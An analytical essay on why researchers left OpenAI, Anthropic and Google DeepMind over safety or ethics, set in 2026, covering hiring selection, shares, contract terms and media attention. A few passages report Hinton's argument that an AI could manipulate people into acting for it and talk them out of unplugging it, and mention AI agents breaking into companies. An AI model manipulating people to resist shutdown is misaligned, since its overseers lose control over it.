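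On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) retold for Chinese readers. One of the eight, Jeff Wu, spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked with the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, OpenAI had to play down the most extreme risks because it stressed the benefits of AI, while Anthropic stressed the risks and so had to portray its competitors as irresponsible. He described both arguments as leading the companies to build more powerful models.

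Kokotajlo, who had talked with people at Anthropic since it began, described the reasoning he kept hearing as a kind of moral debt, in which a company gathers power now by means it admits are risky and promises to use that power for good later. The company can put off keeping that promise as long as rivals keep advancing.

Anthropic's hiring probably had opposing effects on resignations. It attracted people who accepted the case for building AI and so had a reason to stay, but they were also unusually worried about AI, which made them more likely to protest. Which effect is stronger depends on whether staff still believe the case for building. Someone who joined because that case convinced them has a strong reason to leave if it stops convincing them.

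That seems to have happened to Coxon. According to Huxiu, he decided to leave after discussing Anthropic's plans for the coming year with its head of research. He had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it drew near. Some people he talked to no longer expected government rules to arrive in time and had even less hope for international cooperation. He had told TIME that no single event made him resign, so the conversation probably completed a longer change of mind.

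Selection explains DeepMind's few public resignations less well. Many of its researchers had come for the science. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products for Google. These researchers had never accepted an argument about racing responsibly, and might simply leave for more interesting research elsewhere.

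### Somewhere safer to go

Unhappy safety researchers at OpenAI had an obvious alternative in Anthropic. Leike resigned from OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that a handful of other safety staff also left. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research. He could accuse OpenAI of neglecting safety without giving up his field, his access to advanced models or his income.

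An Anthropic researcher with the same complaint had no equivalent employer to move to. Moving to OpenAI would usually have meant joining a company they considered worse. Leaving the frontier labs meant losing access to the best models and early news of their capabilities. Huxiu reports that one interviewee compared leaving a lab to giving up a nationality. It also reports that Coxon saw staying as a way of coping with powerlessness, since insiders could at least watch the next model being trained.

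If this explanation is right, exits should increase as credible jobs appear outside the labs, and they did. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent evaluator. Benton left Anthropic's safety team the same month and wrote in September that he would soon join METR too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, showed that an outside organization could do important work on the newest models.

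DeepMind is a harder case because its staff could always move to Anthropic, and many did. According to Nolan, a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Some may have gone because they trusted Anthropic more on safety, while others were drawn by its shares, its models or the freedom it offered. Few had any reason to criticise Google when they left, so an unknown number of departures over safety may look like ordinary job changes.

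Having a safer employer to move to makes leaving easier but doesn't oblige anyone to speak publicly. Whether critics had that option helps explain why those at OpenAI left and those at Anthropic stayed. It doesn't explain why Leike criticized OpenAI publicly while most people who left DeepMind did not criticize it. That difference may depend on how badly each of them thought their employer had behaved.

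### Arguing inside the company

People who can raise complaints with their employer have less need to take them to the press. Coxon said staff at Anthropic argued a great deal and wrote essays disputing each other's positions. They called themselves "ants" and readily took on lower-status work for the mission. SignalFire reported that employees also praised the company's openness to debate.

Anthropic also had a formal route for complaints. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in 2024 that staff could anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A colleague explained that the reports went through an outside platform to the responsible scaling officer, who was McCandlish at the time. Anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The colleague agreed that it would be better if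 staff could also reach a different director. This system could work for a missed test or a late report, but it was much less useful to someone who thought the whole strategy was wrong.

Internal debate can also give dissenters a hearing without changing anything. Coxon said it was possible at Anthropic to tell colleagues, very politely, that they were about to push the world towards destruction, and then end the video call. Kokotajlo similarly thought OpenAI's leaders were good at listening, agreeing and then doing nothing. People probably delay resigning for as long as they think complaining internally might work. Turner spent months on petitions, memos and contract drafts at DeepMind before resigning, and left an unusually detailed record of what he had tried.

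If channels for dissent explained the contrast with OpenAI, Anthropic's would have to be more effective, and there is little public evidence on that.

### Money

Anthropic's staff had valuable shares at stake in 2026, as the company prepared to go public. Google is already publicly traded, so DeepMind employees can usually sell their shares once they vest. Financial concerns should therefore have discouraged public resignations more at Anthropic than at DeepMind.

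The retention figures roughly fit this, and staff told Nolan that shares in unlisted companies were drawing people away from DeepMind. But the theory does not easily explain OpenAI, which was also unlisted and had the harshest terms. TIME reported that Saunders signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024 to keep the right to sell his equity. He gave the interview anyway, saying it might cost him shares "worth millions of dollars". Kokotajlo refused to sign and, according to Huxiu, eventually kept his shares. Anthropic never linked shares to silence in this way, yet fewer of its former employees spoke publicly.

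Money could still explain the timing of some exits. Companies that go public usually bar employees from selling their shares for some months afterwards. If money has been keeping critics at Anthropic, more of them will probably leave or speak out once staff can sell.

### Contract terms

In mid-2024, after the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "historically included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements" and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

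McCandlish first said that some older agreements were unclear about whether staff could mention them. A person who had signed one replied that theirs explicitly forbade it. McCandlish then said Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered such a confidential agreement, and that it would continue to honour its obligations under agreements that bind both sides. Some people may still be bound by terms like these, but how many is not public.

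Even so, these clauses probably silenced few safety critics. Employers mostly offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigned in protest would usually not have received a severance agreement. Terms in overseas employment contracts could have affected people who resigned, particularly in London. But if the clauses were the main reason for Anthropic's silence, critics would probably have come forward in the two years after it promised not to enforce them against safety criticism, and none did until Sharma.

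DeepMind is better known for restricting where departing staff can work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that it held some British staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, sometimes while still paying them. Fortune (2025) listed "strict noncompetes" and high pay among the ways Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep researchers.

Such clauses do not forbid criticism, but they could still keep people quiet for a while, because someone on paid leave is still an employee and must keep company information confidential. They do not seem to have stopped people from moving into safety work elsewhere, since Engels joined METR within three weeks of leaving.

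The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also introduced tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones about generative AI. According to Nolan's summary, this made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. A safety researcher might see that as a reason to leave, but would have less published evidence to cite afterwards.

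### Google's size and culture

Google has more than 100,000 employees, so someone uncomfortable with one project can often move to another. This became harder as DeepMind organised itself around Gemini. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold, its protein-prediction system, some of them to Gemini work. Robert O'Callahan, who left DeepMind that September, said he could find hardly any project at Google that did not speed up AI.

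Google staff also had a tradition of protesting together over military work and the treatment of colleagues. These protests gave people who objected to a contract a way to act without resigning, but they were less useful to someone who feared superintelligence, because petitioning Sundar Pichai could not prevent it.

Many of the most prominent people who left DeepMind had attractive opportunities elsewhere. David Silver, who led its work on game-playing AI, raised $1.1 billion for a start-up. Founders seeking investment to build AI are unlikely to say publicly that it might be too dangerous to build. The five current and former staff who explained the departures to Nolan cited rivals' cash offers, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares. None mentioned safety, which suggests that most people left DeepMind for other reasons.

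### Which explanations survive September 2026

The people who spoke out that month did not describe their employers as unusually careless. Coxon thought Anthropic was the better of the two companies he had worked for. Neither Engels nor Bilal Chughtai accused Google of breaking a rule. Benton wrote that his warning was "not about one particular company", and blamed competition for making every frontier company invest too little in safety.

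Contract terms are the weakest explanation for the earlier silence, because no known change in either company's agreements would explain why people could speak in September 2026 but not in 2025. Money is only a slightly better explanation. The prospect of Anthropic's listing gave people more financial reason to stay quiet that month than ever before, so if shares had kept them quiet, they would have been unlikely to start speaking then.

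Good conduct and internal debate only partly explain why so few people resigned publicly over safety. They may have persuaded people to stay while the greatest dangers seemed distant, but once people objected to the race between AI companies, neither testing nor debate at one company could satisfy them. Google's size and culture help explain why earlier protests at DeepMind were mostly about military contracts, but they do not explain why Anthropic also had few resignations.

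Selection best explains why Anthropic had so few public resignations. People who joined tended to accept that careful companies should race, but they could later stop believing it. This accounts for both the long silence and the complaints that ended it, since the people who left attacked that assumption. The lack of a safer employer also holds up well as an explanation, given that Benton and Engels both chose one that did not build frontier models. Both explanations are weaker for DeepMind, where staff had long been able to move to Anthropic and many had never accepted that careful companies should race. Quiet departures for rival labs probably explain more of the pattern there than satisfaction with Google does.

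## Ethics departures and catastrophic-risk departures compared

People have left AI companies over two broad kinds of harm. Ethics departures were by people who objected to what AI was already doing to particular people, or soon would do, through biased products, surveillance, weapons or the unpaid use of artists' work. Catastrophic-risk departures were by people who feared mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Dismissals and cut teams don't count as safety-motivated departures, but the table includes them because most people whose job was ethics lost it in one of those ways.

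| Who left | By choice? | Harm feared | How specific the complaint was | Remedy sought | Destination | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a dozen Google staff (Maven, 2018) | Yes | Drone strikes, surveillance | One contract | End it and renounce warfare technology | Mostly not known | Let the contract lapse, banned weapons work until 2025 |
| Timnit Gebru, then Margaret Mitchell (2020–21) | No | Bias and other harms of language models | One paper, then Gebru's firing | Open review of research | Gebru founded DAIR | Dismissed both, later revised its review process |
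| Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker (2022) | Yes | Products harming marginalised groups | Broad, about Google's culture | More influence for staff | DAIR | No known concession |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team (2022–23) | No | Imitation of artists' work | One product | Block living artists' names | Most moved within Microsoft | Cut the team, said it had modified the product |
| Ed Newton-Rex (2023) | Yes | Unpaid use of creators' work | One published policy | Consent before training | Founded Fairly Trained | Thanked him, kept the policy |
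| Alexander Turner (2026) | Yes | Autonomous weapons, surveillance, loss of control | One contract | Binding terms and oversight | None at first | Signed the contract |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | Yes | Misuse, AI taking control | The technology in general | No clear solution | Retirement and public speaking | Thanked him |
| Mrinank Sharma (2026) | Yes | Several linked crises, including AI | Vague | None stated | Planned to study poetry | Thanked him, corrected reports of his role |
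| Jacob Coxon (2026) | Yes | Human extinction | The race, as run by two companies | A joint slowdown, perhaps a temporary ban | Left the industry | Largely agreed, promised outside evaluators |
| Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai (2026) | Yes | Immense harm, possibly extinction | The race | A slower pace | METR (Engels), helping people into safety work (Chughtai) | No reported reply |
| Robert O'Callahan (2026) | Yes | Disaster from superintelligence | His own team's chip project | Slower progress | Independent work on debugging tools | Declined to comment |

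### The differences that hold up

Catastrophic-risk critics nearly always resigned, while ethics staff more often lost their jobs or their teams. The main exception is Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him after he warned that Grok might help people make biological weapons.

Ethics teams were probably more exposed to cuts because their findings interfered with products sooner. A memo about artists' names affected a product that Microsoft was about to launch, whereas a worry about superintelligence seldom delays an imminent release. Timing also mattered, because companies cut ethics teams between 2022 and 2024, when many were saving money or hurrying to sell generative AI. The risk researchers who left in 2026 were in great demand, and Engels had turned down two frontier labs. If that demand protected them, they could lose their jobs in the next downturn too. Meta has already let go of the safety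 specialists it hired from Virtue AI.

The other lasting difference is what people objected to. Most ethics critics challenged a decision that one company could reverse. Google, for example, let the Maven contract lapse. Coxon, Engels and Chughtai objected to a race that no company could end alone, which makes it harder to say what would have satisfied them and easier for an employer to agree with them.

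Dario Amodei told CNN that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but to the whole industry, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. But Coxon's thread had criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web, he thought their safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure on it. Amodei could agree with the general warning without answering that criticism.

Jeff Dean spoke for Google after both Gebru's exit and Hinton's. In 2020 he told staff that Gebru's paper ignored too much relevant research. In 2023 he praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" and his decade at Google, as MyJoyOnline reported. Gebru had accused the company of suppressing research, while Hinton had called it a "proper steward" of AI (Fortune (2023)), so Dean had nothing to rebut in his case.

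Ethics complaints are also easier to check than warnings about extinction, because nobody can measure the odds of extinction the way researchers measure software's error rates. A study by Gebru and the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that face-analysis software had an error rate of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

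### Cases that break the pattern

Some ethics critics left by choice rather than being pushed out. The Maven critics resigned over one contract, Newton-Rex over one policy, and other staff over Google's Pentagon work in 2026. None of them worked on an ethics team. Newton-Rex ran an audio team, and the Maven critics whose jobs are known were engineers. Working on an ethics team seems to have been riskier than raising an ethical objection from elsewhere, because a company that no longer wants criticism can cut the team hired to provide it. Hanna and Dylan Baker did work on an ethics team, but they resigned, and their letters criticised Google's whole culture.

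O'Callahan is an exception among the catastrophic-risk departures, because he feared superintelligence but resigned over his own team's plan for chips that would make AI cheaper and faster. Cancelling the chips probably would not have kept him, though, since he objected to speeding up AI at all.

Turner belongs in both groups. He left over a contract that he thought allowed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in October 2026 he told a conference in India that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. The gossip site RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported the figure, which is much higher than the minimum estimate of 10 per cent given by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Turner's reason for resigning was much narrower than this fear. He had spent months trying to change the terms of one contract,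 perhaps because he could hope to influence that decision.

### The dispute over Hinton

The argument between the two camps flared up in the first week of May 2023, when Hinton left Google. Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the Signal Foundation, called his interviews a "redemption tour". In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said he hadn't shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking real risks much earlier in their careers, and that she hadn't seen him at any of the protests she helped organise at Google.

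Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially after Gebru's exit (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). She called it a privilege to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he decided not to comment because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about her firing. This is a fair reason for not taking sides on whether she resigned, but a weaker one for saying nothing about research review, since Reuters reported within weeks of her departure that Google had been asking authors to soften critical papers.

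Whittaker argued that people who say nothing when a company punishes a colleague are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". Such an environment should also worry people who fear catastrophe, because a researcher who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon needs the same protection as one who finds that it discriminates. A year later, the "Right to Warn" letter from OpenAI and DeepMind staff asked for similar protection.

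Hinton told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Whittaker agreed that it was easier but doubted that it was more effective, because workers who refuse together can stop a project. Engineers' refusal to build a secure system for Google during the Maven protests supports her view, but the petition against Google's 2026 Pentagon contract failed.

The camps also disagreed about which harm matters most. On CNN, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the risk of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Whittaker found this stunning because present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work. She thought Hinton really meant that these harms were not existential to him.

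Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter ethics team that Elon Musk eliminated, similarly told Rolling Stone that the people most worried about extinction tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality. Their circumstances may explain why they think of a danger first, but they have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Hinton replied in Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently", but that losing our place as the most intelligent beings was the more serious threat to humanity. Innovation Leader reported that he also put bias first when listing six risks of AI at another event. Hinton was comparing how much harm each risk could do to humanity, while Whittaker was focusing on the people already being harmed. Someone could accept Hinton's ranking and still want to spend more on reducing present harms,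 if they thought an AI takeover was very unlikely or did not know how to prevent it.

A lot therefore depends on how likely a takeover is. Whittaker saw no evidence that language models had "the spark of consciousness" and said people could always unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. He told a conference that systems trained on everything people have written about manipulation could "get us to pull levers" on their behalf, O'Brien reported. Such a system could talk people out of unplugging it.

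Events since then have given each side evidence for its concerns. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to call loss of control "largely kind of made up", as Whittaker did in 2023. Grok's fake sexual images of real women were the kind of harm that Mitchell accused Hinton of skipping over.

The charge of distraction also came from the industry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, said talk of extinction was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". The charge is right only if concern about one danger takes attention away from the other, and neither Gomez nor Whittaker offered evidence that it did. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is a counterexample. He had warned about biased data and automated weapons for years before he also began calling for a pause on more powerful systems.

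Both camps complain about the power of AI companies. Whittaker said that "a handful of corporations" would decide what AI does and whom it serves. Coxon said that nobody should gamble with humanity's future from a private company's Slack. Google could remove the leaders of a team that criticised its products, and Anthropic needed only a vote of its own board to drop its promise to pause. Protecting employees who speak up and letting outside evaluators publish their findings would help with both problems.

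### Whether the gap has narrowed

By 2026 the gap had narrowed a little, mainly because people who feared catastrophe had taken up issues that ethics staff had long raised. Hinton criticised Google in 2025 for reversing its position on military AI, and Turner resigned over a military contract the next year.

Gebru's position has changed much less. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, the Argentine site MDZ reported her view that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to promote a false story about superintelligence. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* also says she thinks politicians now react to company announcements so fast that they write bad laws, and gives Senator Bernie Sanders's bills as an example.

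But she also said competition between companies preparing to go public makes them forget ethics when they release products. Coxon had predicted that competition would make companies skip steps in checking their models. She and Coxon disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, but they explain companies' bad behavior in nearly the same way.

They may also disagree about remedies. In a CNN interview in late 2026, Gebru argued that treating AI as a national security matter can take decisions about it out of public debate (Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*). Many people who fear extinction want governments to agree on limits and inspect the labs, and security officials would probably do much of that work in secret. Coxon's side could answer that the labs already make these decisions in private, but Gebru could still reasonably ask who would hold the officials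 to account.

### Press and political attention

Gebru's exit was big news. Thousands of people signed the petition against it, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the circumstances of her departure, according to AIWI, though six months later her former team was still waiting for Google to apologise to her. In 2026 she was chosen from 200 nominees for the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel" (BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026)).

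Politicians responded to the two groups differently. After the ethics departures, their inquiries focused on one company, Google. Nine members of Congress wrote to it about Gebru, and Jack Poulson's exit over the Dragonfly search engine added to the questions it faced in the Senate. After Coxon resigned, politicians in both American parties and in Britain talked about the whole industry, and some proposed bans. In November 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more AI engineers and scientists needed to warn Congress before it would act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

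The press also covered the two kinds of departure differently. Reports on Gebru were largely about whether Google had treated her fairly. Fortune (2020) noted that Black women made up 1.6 per cent of Google's American workforce, and that more of them had been leaving. This was important, but it drew attention away from what her paper said about language models. By contrast, Hinton made the front page of The New York Times for his warning about the technology. Journalists naturally ask whether a dismissal was fair before they ask whether the critic was right, but the first question doesn't arise when someone resigns on good terms.

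Later accounts can leave out ethics departures altogether. Lichtenberg, explaining the reaction to Coxon in September 2026, counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements since 2023. The list starts with Hinton, so it excludes Gebru and the Maven resignations, which came earlier. It also omits Newton-Rex and Turner, who left after Hinton.

Seniority helps explain why people listened to Hinton, who had won the highest prize in computing. But Coxon, whom few people had heard of, received far more attention than Gebru, who had co-led a team and published well-known research. Senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon, though, while Google's senior managers disputed Gebru's account.

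Timing explains more of the difference in reaction. When Gebru left, most people had never used a chatbot. ChatGPT was five months old when Hinton resigned, and by the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had broken into real companies and voters were angry about data centres. But Newton-Rex resigned only six months after Hinton, and Turner explained his exit the same summer Coxon resigned. Neither drew a comparable reaction.

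The most likely reason for that is the scale of the claimed harm. A warning that AI might kill everyone applies to every reader, but readers can think of a drone contract or a composer's royalties as somebody else's problem. Critics like Whittaker object to this most, because it means that public concern depends on whether powerful people can imagine themselves as victims.

The role of race and gender is harder to assess. Whittaker said the people who raised concerns earliest and most concretely were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of colour. She thought they were easy to ignore until "the father" said the same thing, a dig at Hinton's nickname, the "godfather of AI". The Daily Dot reported that when Hinton left Google, many people in the field pointed to the women the company had pushed out after they spoke up while still in their jobs.

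The cases fit her argument, but they also fit the other explanations. Hinton, Sharma, Coxon, Joe Benton, Engels, Chughtai and O'Callahan all left Google or Anthropic by choice and gave broad warnings about the danger of AI, and all are men. But men who left over ethics, such as Newton-Rex and Poulson, got much less attention than Coxon, so gender can't be the whole explanation. These cases include no woman who resigned from Google or Anthropic warning of extinction, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention to Coxon and Hinton came from what they said and how much from who they were.
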